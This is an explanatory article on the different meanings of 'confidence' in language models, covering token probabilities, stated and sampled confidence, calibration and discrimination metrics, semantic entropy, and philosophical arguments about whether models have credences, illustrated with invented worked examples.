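# What "confidence" means in language models: token probability, model confidence, evidence strength and user confidence

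## Four quantities that share the word confidence

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. People who write about these models use "confidence" for at least four quantities: the probability a model gives to its next piece of text, an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, the strength of the evidence for that answer, and how strongly a reader believes it. These four can have very different values for the same sentence.

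In an invented example, someone asks an assistant when a small-town library opened, and it replies, "The library opened in 1911." After "opened in", the model gave "1911" a probability of 0.62. When the same person asks again in 20 new conversations, nine answers give 1911, and the rest give other years or "I don't know". When asked how sure it is, the model responds "90%". The only source anyone can find is one undated web page. A reader who has seen only the original reply puts the chance that it is right at 95%.

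| Quantity | What it is about | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Which piece of text comes next, given all the text before it | 0.62 |
| Model confidence | How likely the model's answer is to be right, according to a named method | 45% from repeated answers; 90% from the model's own report |
| Evidence strength | How well the available sources and data support the claim, whoever makes it | Weak: one undated web page |
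| User confidence | How likely a reader thinks it is that the answer is right | 95% |

### How a model produces a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) explains that the model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The software around the model then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The library opened in", for example, "1911" has a probability of 0.62, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.38. The example treats the year as one token, though many real models would split it into two. Unless developers have connected a search tool, this loop has no separate step that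 looks the year up.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token in enormous amounts of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls the product of this stage a base model. A base model continues text, so when given a question about a library, it may answer the question or add three more questions about libraries.

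Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer. For mathematics and code, they can instead reward answers that pass a program's checks. An assistant's probabilities therefore reflect what raters preferred and what passed the checks, as well as the base model's only target, the next token in text that somebody wrote.

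### Token probability and model confidence

A token probability describes how likely a token is to come next in a text. For a base model, you can test this directly by collecting many passages in which the model gave some token a probability of 0.62 and checking whether that token came next in about 62% of them. Suppose the model gives "1911" a probability of 0.62 in a sentence about when a library opened. Learning that the library opened in 1912 would not show the 0.62 to be wrong, because people may well have written 1911. The test is harder to define for a post-trained assistant, because no author has already written the reply that the model is supposed to predict. The probability still describes how often the software will pick "1911" at that point in the text, provided it samples from the model's probabilities without changing them.

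Anyone who runs a model with published parameters can read its token probabilities, but commercial assistants often don't give users access to them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user says to expect the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" from much of the GPT-5 series, though the same user got some probabilities from GPT-5.1. A forum post is weak evidence about a company's policy, but it illustrates that access can differ between models.

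Model confidence is the probability that a model's answer is correct. This follows the usual definition for people: Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, treat a person's confidence as the probability that a judgement he or she has just made is correct. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* describes this as the leading theory of what people report when they say how sure they are, although behavioural tests have given mixed results. We can estimate how likely a language model's answers are to be right without settling whether it has anything that should be called belief.

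Keeling and Street sort the methods for estimating a model's confidence into three groups. The first is to ask the model how confident it is. The answer is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. The second is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 95 of 100 answers name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the estimate is about 95%. The third is to present the claim, ask "True or false?", and read the probability of the token "True". In the library example, the stated confidence is 90% and counting gives 45%, so "the model's confidence" has no definite value until somebody specifies the method.

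Two details help explain why the figures can differ so much. First, *ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on training models to report their confidence, points out that an expression such as "Confidence: 80%" is a sequence of tokens like any other, and that language models get no explicit training in producing it accurately. The library assistant's "90%" was sampled in the same way as its "1911". Second, the 0.62 applies only once the reply has begun "The library opened in", so it leaves out every conversation in which the reply began differently, for instance with "I don't know". Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that even an identical answer gets a different score from its token probabilities when the text before it changes. There are also several ways to turn token probabilities into a probability for a whole answer, and they can give different results.

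Stated confidence and repeated answers have the advantage that anyone who can type a question can collect them. A poor record over many answers would show them wrong. Calibration and discrimination, described below, measure that record.

### Evidence strength and user confidence

Evidence strength is how well the available sources support a claim, regardless of who makes it. The evidence for 1911 would be the same if a librarian or a different model had given that year. Anyone who looks for sources can assess it, and others can dispute the assessment by pointing to those sources. One undated web page is weak support because nobody can tell who wrote it or what the writer relied on. Calling it weak would understate the support if the page turned out to be a transcript of the town council's minutes, and overstate it if the author had copied the year from a chatbot. The library may still have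 opened in 1911, since a claim can be true even when the evidence for it is weak.

You also can't tell from a probability how much evidence supports it. A sensible estimate of a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and still 0.5 after 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses, but the second estimate rests on far more evidence. A person can therefore be more or less confident in the same probability, depending on how many observations support it. *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning* relies on this distinction in a psychological study where people estimated changing probabilities and rated their confidence in the estimates.

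Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, similarly distinguish when to believe an output from what evidence supports it. They use "evidence" to mean the model's training data, which researchers try to trace by identifying the most influential examples. Evidence strength here includes any source that bears on the claim, even if the model never processed it.

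In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call user confidence "human confidence" and define it as a person's estimate of the probability that the model's answer is right, based only on the language of the answer. In their made-up multiple-choice example, the model assigns a probability of 0.46 to its chosen option, a person who reads its explanation estimates 0.95, and the chosen option is wrong. The 0.46 is the model confidence, which they compute by comparing the token probabilities of the answer letters.

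Researchers measure user confidence by asking readers for a number, as in experiments on how people interpret model answers. The reader of the library reply had only one sentence to judge from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that this is normal, since people who use an assistant see its text but not its probabilities. The reader's 95% can be checked in the same way as the model's 90%: of the many answers that readers rate at 95%, about 95% should be right.

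### Calibration and discrimination

A single wrong answer cannot show that a confidence of 90% was wrong, because a 90% estimate allows for one mistake in ten. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy over many answers, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the level of the scores. If a model answers ten questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets seven right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated on those questions but has no discrimination, because ten identical figures cannot help anyone find the three mistakes.

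Expected calibration error, or ECE, is a common measure of miscalibration. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

The ten answers form one group with a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7, so their ECE is 0, the best possible value.

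The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence. A perfect score is 1. In the example, seven right and three wrong answers make 21 possible pairs. Every pair is tied on confidence, and a tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

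Other sets of ten answers show that the two properties can vary separately. The last row of the table below uses Fleming and Lau's example of a person who gets 60% of judgements right, rating each correct one at 90% confidence and each error at 80%. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

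| Ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten, seven of them right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 100% on five, all right; 40% on five, two of them right | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 90% on six, all right; 80% on four, all wrong | 0.38 | 1 | 0.26 |

The person in the last row is badly overconfident, but their scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Somebody who knew this could read every "90%" as "right" and every "80%" as "wrong". Relabelling can't separate the answers that all get a constant 70%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or shrinking the scale doesn't change it.

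ECE depends on how answers are grouped. If all ten answers in the last row are in one group, average confidence is 0.86, accuracy is 0.6, and ECE falls from 0.38 to 0.26, although no answer has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize researchers for rarely justifying their grouping choices. They also point out that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, as in the first row.

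Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use, because a ranking doesn't show how far to trust a given confidence score. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want evaluators to put discrimination first. In the studies they review, AUROC mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. The disagreement seems to be partly about how confidence scores are used, since a reader deciding how far to rely on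 one answer needs a calibrated score, while a developer deciding which answers to withhold needs a good ranking.

### Inferences from one quantity to another

People often infer one of these quantities from another without noticing. For example, they may assume that a model is confident because its wording sounds certain. "The library opened in 1911" is a plain statement, a claim with no marker of certainty or doubt. Because it has no hedge (a word or phrase such as "perhaps" or "I think" that weakens a claim), its assertiveness, which is how certain the wording sounds to a reader, may be high. A reader who infers model confidence from assertiveness would then expect the model to give 1911 nearly every time it is asked.

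A reader who thinks "the model is sure, so it is right" is inferring the facts from model confidence. Yona and colleagues define model confidence independently of truth. They call a model uncertain if it would be likely to give a conflicting answer when asked again, and they call a confident error an "honest mistake". A reader who also takes an unhedged sentence as a sign that the model is sure can go from that one sentence to a user confidence of 95%.

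People who reason that *it has a high probability, so it is well supported* are using a token probability, whether the 0.62 or a higher value such as 0.99, to judge the strength of the evidence. Their reasoning is that a year repeated in many documents will receive a high token probability, and that many documents make good evidence.

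## From the probability of a token to a degree of belief

A token probability belongs to one token, but a claim such as "The library opened in 1911" takes a whole sentence. Before anyone can judge the claim by the model's probabilities, they have to combine them into one number for the answer, a token score. The simplest token score is the probability that the model produces exactly that string of text. For an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, written after a prompt x, the chain rule of probability gives

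P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Suppose the model in the library example gives "The" a probability of 0.70, then "library" 0.95, "opened" 0.80, "in" 0.90 and "1911" 0.62. The product is about 0.30.

The rule is exact, so if you asked the same question many times, about 30% of the replies would begin with these five tokens. But 30% isn't the probability that the library opened in 1911. The model also gives that year more often than that, in nine of the 20 replies in the example, or 45%. The other 15 percentage points would come from replies such as "It opened in 1911".

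### Competing wordings

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so when the same claim can be worded in different ways, its probability is split among those wordings. In another invented example, a model answers "Who directed *Fight Club*?" with one of four replies.

| Reply | Probability | Director it names |
|---|---|---|
| "Lynch" | 0.32 | David Lynch |
| "Fincher" | 0.28 | David Fincher |
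| "David Fincher" | 0.25 | David Fincher |
| "The director is David Fincher" | 0.15 | David Fincher |

The most likely string is "Lynch", but the most likely meaning is Fincher, with a probability of 0.28 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.68. Fincher directed the film, so choosing the most likely string gives the wrong answer.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and showed it in real models. Given the options "USA" and "Canada" for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, gives "USA" the higher probability. If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because people rarely write that form of the name.

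To correct for this, they divide the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:". A rare wording then no longer counts against an option. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on the multiple-choice test OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 58% to 54% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a text continues. The ratio can exceed 1, so it ranks the options but does not give their probabilities.

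Higher accuracy doesn't prove that competing wordings had caused the errors. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) calculated an upper limit on how many predictions this competition could change. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total would be 0.45, still below 0.55. When instruction-tuned models were given the list of options and two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of their predictions on the study's three datasets. The problem therefore seems minor for multiple-choice tests in that format, but it is harder to dismiss when a model answers freely, as chat assistants usually do.

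### Length and averaging

Each additional token multiplies the string's probability by a number no greater than 1, so a long reply can never be more probable than its opening words. Keeling and Street calculate that 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014. A careful explanation can easily be that long, and its low probability as a string does not mean that it is almost certainly false.

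A common remedy is to average over the tokens. Holtzman and colleagues describe this as standard practice, which people had adopted because it gave better results. One takes the mean of the logarithms of the token probabilities. Converted back into a probability, this is the geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The score for the 50 words is 0.8, whatever the length. But averaging gives every token the same weight, even though a sentence's truth may depend on just one. If a ten-token sentence has nine tokens at 0.99 and a date at 0.4, its geometric mean is about 0.90. Forty more tokens at 0.99 would raise it to 0.97 without making the date any more likely to be right.

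Taking the lowest token probability instead would pick out the 0.4 here. But a token can also have a low probability because the same thing could be said in other words. In the library reply, "The" has a probability of 0.70, not far above the 0.62 for "1911", but the 0.70 reflects only that the reply might have begun with "It".

### Text that follows a mistake

In the chain rule, each token's probability is conditional on all the earlier tokens, including any wrong ones. Suppose an assistant is asked who directed *Fight Club*. It has written "The director is David", and the software then draws "Lynch", which had a probability of 0.1. The model may now give a very high probability to "who also made *Mulholland Drive*", since Lynch did make that film and texts about him often mention it. Those later probabilities are conditional on the text having named Lynch, so they give no information about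 who directed *Fight Club*.

Averaging makes this worse, because the answer gets a higher score as the assistant adds more detail about the wrong director. If ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 follow the wrong name, the geometric mean from "Lynch" onwards is about 0.77, and with 40 such tokens it rises to about 0.90.

In the test set-up of *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, models cannot distinguish tokens they wrote from tokens someone else supplied. In later calculations, a model therefore processes a mistake in its own answer the same way as a statement in the user's question.

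### Sampling settings and post-training

So far, the examples have assumed that each token has one definite probability. In practice, the figure depends on a setting called temperature. The network computes a raw score x for each token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula that Keeling and Street give as

p_k = e^(x_k / T) ÷ Σ e^(x_i / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature gives more of the probability to the leading tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only two other years compete with 1911.

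| Temperature | "1911" | "1912" | "1910" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The order stays the same, but the probability of "1911" ranges from 0.48 to 0.81 for the same network and question. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 and a temperature of 1, top-p sampling would keep only "1911", and a hundred answers to the question would all give that year.

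Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no cut-off as the least arbitrary choice, because training typically uses that temperature. This keeps the software's settings out of the measurement, but it can't undo post-training, which changes the raw scores. Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. Temperature never changes the order of the options within a question, so the adjustment's success suggests that post-training had mainly made the probabilities on those tests too extreme or not extreme enough. The models were from 2022 and had at most 52 billion parameters, so the same correction may not work for current assistants.

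### Questions about chance

Some prompts have no right answer for a model to be confident about. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to roll a die, flip a coin, pick a playing card and act out seven other random choices, replying only with the result. They ran each prompt five times, then five more times with an added phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random".

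GPT-4.1 replied "4" to every request to roll a die. The average probability of that token was 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt asked for a fair die. A real die lands on four with probability 0.167. Both models also answered "heads" to every coin flip, with probabilities of almost 1. Yet both could give the correct odds when the researchers discussed the scenarios with them in chat.

Five runs per prompt give only rough averages, and the DeepSeek-Chat figures are hard to explain. DeepSeek-Chat replied "4" in all five runs of the plain die prompt, although the average probability of that token was 0.3. If each run had independently produced "4" with probability 0.3, all five would do so less than once in 400 attempts. GPT-4.1's answers and probabilities are at least consistent with each other.

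The 0.96 is the probability that the software prints "4". It can't be confidence that the die shows a four, because there was no die. The two are easier to confuse when the question is about a real event. A model may be almost certain that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a four, but that certainty is about the odds. If a model imitated a fair die correctly, its answers would vary from run to run, and any method that treats variation as doubt would give it a low confidence. Toney-Wails and Wails therefore recommend checking separately whether an answer is possible, as all the answers in their study were, and whether the probabilities match the odds.

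### Scores that come closer to model confidence

Researchers have several ways around these problems, and each of them relies on assumptions of its own.

**Normalising over answer options** works when a question has a fixed list of answers. It divides each option's probability by the total for all the options, so that the results add up to 1. Kadavath and colleagues put lettered options in the prompt, so that every answer was a single token such as "B". This removes differences in answer length and most of the splitting of probability between wordings of the same answer. Their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests in this format. The researchers wouldn't expect the same calibration without visible options, since probability would be split between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

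The method assumes that the list covers the answers worth considering. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became significantly worse. Normalising can also make a weak preference look like a strong one. If a model gives a probability of 0.02 to option A, 0.01 to option B and 0.97 to replies that choose neither, the normalised figure for A is 0.67.

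**P(True)** applies the true-or-false method to free-form answers. In Kadavath and colleagues' version, the model answers the question, then receives a second prompt containing that answer and judges whether it is true. Because the answer is now part of the prompt, the probabilities of its tokens are no longer multiplied into the score, however long the answer is.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and programming. It separated right answers from wrong ones better in larger models. It was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them, but the examples did little to improve the separation of right and wrong answers, as measured by AUROC. Models tended to rate their own answers too favourably. Showing a model several of its other answers to the same question before asking it to judge one answer helped.

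The P(True) method assumes that the probability of the word "True" after such a prompt is an assessment of the claim, and that a differently worded prompt would give a similar probability. Experiments with different scoring prompts can test the second assumption. P(True) also can't depend on who proposed the answer, because the model processes its own tokens the same way as anyone else's. "1911" would get the same score in the same prompt if a person, rather than the model, had written it.

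**Agreement among samples**, which gave the 45% in the library example, automatically adds up the different wordings of an answer. Small samples make the result imprecise. With nine out of 20 replies agreeing, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. The count also depends on the temperature and any cut-off, and somebody has to decide whether "1911" and "the spring of 1911" agree. The method relies on a model varying its replies when it doesn't have the right answer, but a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time and score 100%.

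**Semantic entropy** summarises the disagreement among all the sampled answers in a single number. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compute it by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and adding up the probabilities in each group. Two answers belong in one group if each entails the other. The entropy of the groups is

H = −Σ q_c log₂ q_c

where q_c is the share of the probability that belongs to group c. It is 0 bits when all the answers mean the same thing and 1 bit when they split evenly between two meanings. For the *Fight Club* example, the groups are Fincher at 0.68 and Lynch at 0.32:

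H = −(0.68 × log₂ 0.68 + 0.32 × log₂ 0.32) ≈ 0.38 + 0.53 ≈ 0.90 bits

Applying the formula to the four strings separately would give 1.95 bits. More than half of that apparent uncertainty comes from the choice between three ways of naming Fincher.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one. They sampled ten answers per question and tested 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy predicted the models' mistakes with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact strings and 0.70 for P(True). A version that replaces probabilities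 with counts performed about as well, so the method also works for models whose probabilities are hidden.

Long answers have to be split up before their uncertainty can be measured. If a model resamples a sentence from a biography, it may write about the person's family in one run and their profession in the next, which shows uncertainty about the order of the facts, not the facts themselves. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of new answers to those questions.

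The grouping can also be wrong. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The software put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, although the answers were compatible and correct.

Semantic entropy also can't reveal mistakes that a model makes consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) found such a case in Gemma3-1B, a small Google model that gave consistent but wrong answers and so had an entropy close to zero. The study used at most 50 questions per test, enough to illustrate the problem but not to estimate how common it is. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the limitation. Semantic entropy measures the uncertainty in one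 model's answers, but not the uncertainty about whether that model is the right one.

Entropy describes the whole set of answers to a question, not the probability that a particular answer is right, so "Lynch" and "Fincher" have the same entropy, 0.90 bits. A developer can use that figure to decide which questions the assistant shouldn't answer. The model's confidence in "Fincher" is the earlier figure of 0.68.

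### Whether language models have credences

Many researchers treat scores like these as measurements of what a model believes. For instance, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that there is no "stable underlying semantic belief". Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a credence of 99% that Paris is in France is a very strong belief about Paris, not a belief that there is a 99% chance of Paris being in France.

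Keeling and Street ask what researchers mean when they attribute credences to language models, whether such credences exist, and whether anyone can measure them. Their *semantic claim* is that researchers usually mean these attributions literally. The attributions seem to describe a fact about the model, and researchers support them with measurements. "The model is 95% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" concerns a film and its director, so it can't be shorthand for the probability that one token follows another. Many researchers also say they want honest models, not just useful, calibrated numbers, which a model could produce by imitating a well-calibrated person.

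This is an argument about researchers' intentions, and the evidence for it is what some of them have written about their aims.

Their *metaphysical claim* is that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They give little weight to a model's reports about itself, since training teaches it to imitate the language of people who do have credences. They think it is more promising to ask whether credences would best explain what models can do. For example, some models can move through a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout. Having degrees of confidence about where things are would explain this ability, but so might relying on statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task.

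Researchers have also trained classifiers that use a network's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street think this suggests that the network contains information about truth. A belief-like state would need more than that, and a credence would also have to come in degrees.

Keeling and Street's *epistemic claim* is that the usual methods might fail to measure credences even if models have them. A stated confidence is one random draw from several figures the model could have given. Sampling many answers avoids that problem, and sampling at a temperature of 1 without excluding unlikely tokens removes the distortion from the sampling settings. But they still see no explanation of why a model's credence should match how often it gives an answer.

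Keeling and Street look for a "bridge principle", a rule for deriving a credence in a proposition from token probabilities. One might ask "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the credence. But "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim, so the rule should add up the probabilities of all affirmative tokens. Some probability will still go to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so one might divide the affirmative total by the total for affirmative and negative tokens. This leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Any such rule also gives different results for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and there is no reason to prefer one version.

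### A definition of credence from token probabilities

Hofweber and colleagues defend a rule of the same form as the one that Keeling and Street reject. They ask "Is it the case that p?", where p is the proposition, and define the model's credence as

cr(p) = as(p) ÷ (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. If assenting replies total 0.60, dissenting replies total 0.20, and the rest goes to replies such as "As an AI language model, I cannot address this", the credence is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

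Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies deliberately. They hold that a speaker should say "I am certain" only if their credence is very high, and that a model can follow or break this rule. Checking whether it does requires determining its credence without using the hedges. This reason for the omission answers part of Keeling and Street's objection, but the omission can still lead to odd results. If a model gives 0.01 to "yes", 0.001 to "no" and nearly all the rest to "possibly", the formula yields a credence of 0.91, although the model would almost always reply "possibly". The result also still depends on how the question is worded.

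Hofweber and colleagues argue that having a number isn't enough for a belief, because a belief is defective if it is false, whereas imagining that you are a head chef isn't defective when you aren't one. The internal states of a base model have the function of predicting text, and a state that helps predict a popular falsehood performs that function well. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, even granting for the sake of argument that their internal states represent the world. Post-training that rewards truthful answers could give some of those states the function of being true, though they concede that human feedback may reward only what the raters believe to be true. Training on text selected for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might also give states this function.

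Hofweber and colleagues argue that if a model has beliefs that aim at truth, norms of coherence apply to it. It shouldn't believe both a proposition and its negation, and its credences should obey the laws of probability, so that cr(p) and cr(not p) add up to 1. They rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. To illustrate it, suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not p. We can measure inaccuracy by squared error, as the Brier score does.

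| Credences in p and not-p | Total squared error if p is true | Total squared error if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, are more accurate whether p is true or false. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whichever propositions are true. Anyone who wants accurate credences therefore has a reason to make them coherent.

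The formula for cr(p) doesn't guarantee coherence, since a model may assent to both a claim and its negation when asked about them separately. Hofweber and colleagues would say that such a model has credences but is irrational. A critic could instead take the contradiction as evidence that the formula doesn't measure credences. This is hard to settle with existing models because their training text contradicts itself, and a model that contradicts itself may have learned that text accurately. In related experiments, Hofweber and colleagues train new models on partly artificial text with a known amount of contradiction. They report that the models' probabilities track that amount, and that current methods of changing a model's beliefs fall far short of ideal Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising credences in light of evidence.

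### Representational and interpretationist views

How serious these objections are depends on what a credence is. On a representational view, a credence is an internal state that represents a proposition, comes in degrees and helps cause the system's behaviour. Keeling and Street call this view mentalism and think researchers have it in mind, because researchers expect credences to give them insight into how a model processes information. Such a state wouldn't have to be biological if what matters is its role in the system, so a digital network could have one.

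Keeling and Street contrast this with behaviourism, which is common in economics. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, the person can be described as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences. For a behaviourist, having those credences is just choosing in that way. Interpretationists consider more of the behaviour. They hold that a system has the credences that make the best overall sense of its answers, hedges and choices, provided that some assignment of credences does so.

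The two approaches treat a conflict between methods differently. The library assistant gives 1911 in 45% of its answers but states a confidence of 90%. On a representational view, one or both methods may be inaccurate, and the network could still contain a definite credence. Finding it would require looking for an internal state that affects both the answers and the stated confidence, as experiments inside the network try to do. On an interpretationist view, the conflict itself counts against the model having a definite credence, unless the rest of its behaviour favours one figure.

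An interpretationist can partly answer the problem of bridge principles. We don't need a rule for combining "Yes" and "probably", because both are behaviour that a single credence might explain. If a model mostly replies "yes", sometimes replies "probably" and usually looks the matter up when it has a search tool, a fairly high credence short of certainty would explain all three. If the model's answers differed between two phrasings of a question, that would make the credence less precise, but it wouldn't show that the credence doesn't exist. People's answers also vary with the wording of a question, and few would conclude that people have no degrees of belief.

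Critics can object that this makes credences too easy to have. Hofweber and colleagues note that people can learn a great deal from a dictionary, although it seems doubtful that the dictionary knows anything. An interpretationist can answer that a dictionary's behaviour is so simple that attributing credences to it explains nothing. Temperature is harder for the interpretationist to deal with. If the system includes the sampling software, lowering the temperature makes its answers more uniform, and an interpretationist might have to say that its credences have become more extreme, even though the network has received no new information about the library. To avoid that conclusion, the interpretationist has to attribute credences to the network alone and explain why one temperature setting reveals them better than another. This again raises Keeling and Street's question about how a credence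 is linked to a frequency of answers.

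## Experiments that compare token scores with stated confidence

A model's token score can suggest that an answer is doubtful even when its stated confidence is 90%. Researchers can compare the two measures by collecting thousands of such answers, checking which are right, and seeing which measure predicted this better. Those who tried this in 2023 and 2024 reached conflicting conclusions.

### The early disagreement

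Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five assistants for a guess and the probability that it was right. The questions came from trivia quizzes, science exams and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than what the paper calls the model's conditional probability. On trivia, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the conditional probability. Asking for several guesses also improved calibration. GPT-3.5's ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four.

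Token probabilities weren't available for many of the models, so the researchers estimated the conditional probability by sampling ten answers and taking the share that gave the most common one. For those models, the apparent advantage of stated confidence is therefore over agreement among samples rather than over token scores.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, made a similar comparison and favoured agreement between answers over stated confidence. With GPT-3.5, agreement among five answers had an average AUROC of 0.73 over five datasets, against 0.56 for stated confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.93 and 0.55. The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. When Xiong and colleagues asked for several guesses, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than agreement, with an average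 ECE of 0.178 against 0.187, but it was still worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.65.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, scored each answer by the average log probability of its tokens. The models stated their confidence only as "certain" or "uncertain", so the researchers used a fifth of the questions to find the best cut-off for the token score and treated answers below it as uncertain. They then counted how often "certain" went with a right answer and "uncertain" with a wrong one. For ChatGPT on questions from Google searches, the token score matched in 67% of cases and the model's own label in 53%.

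The advantage was larger on less common questions, such as those that name a celebrity's little-known parent and ask for a child of that parent, where the figures were 88% and 68%. But ChatGPT answered only 13% of these correctly, so calling every answer uncertain would have matched about 87% of the time. The token score did little better, even with a cut-off chosen for the dataset. It was informative on the Google questions, where calling every answer uncertain would have matched only about 58% of the time.

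### One answer, several token scores

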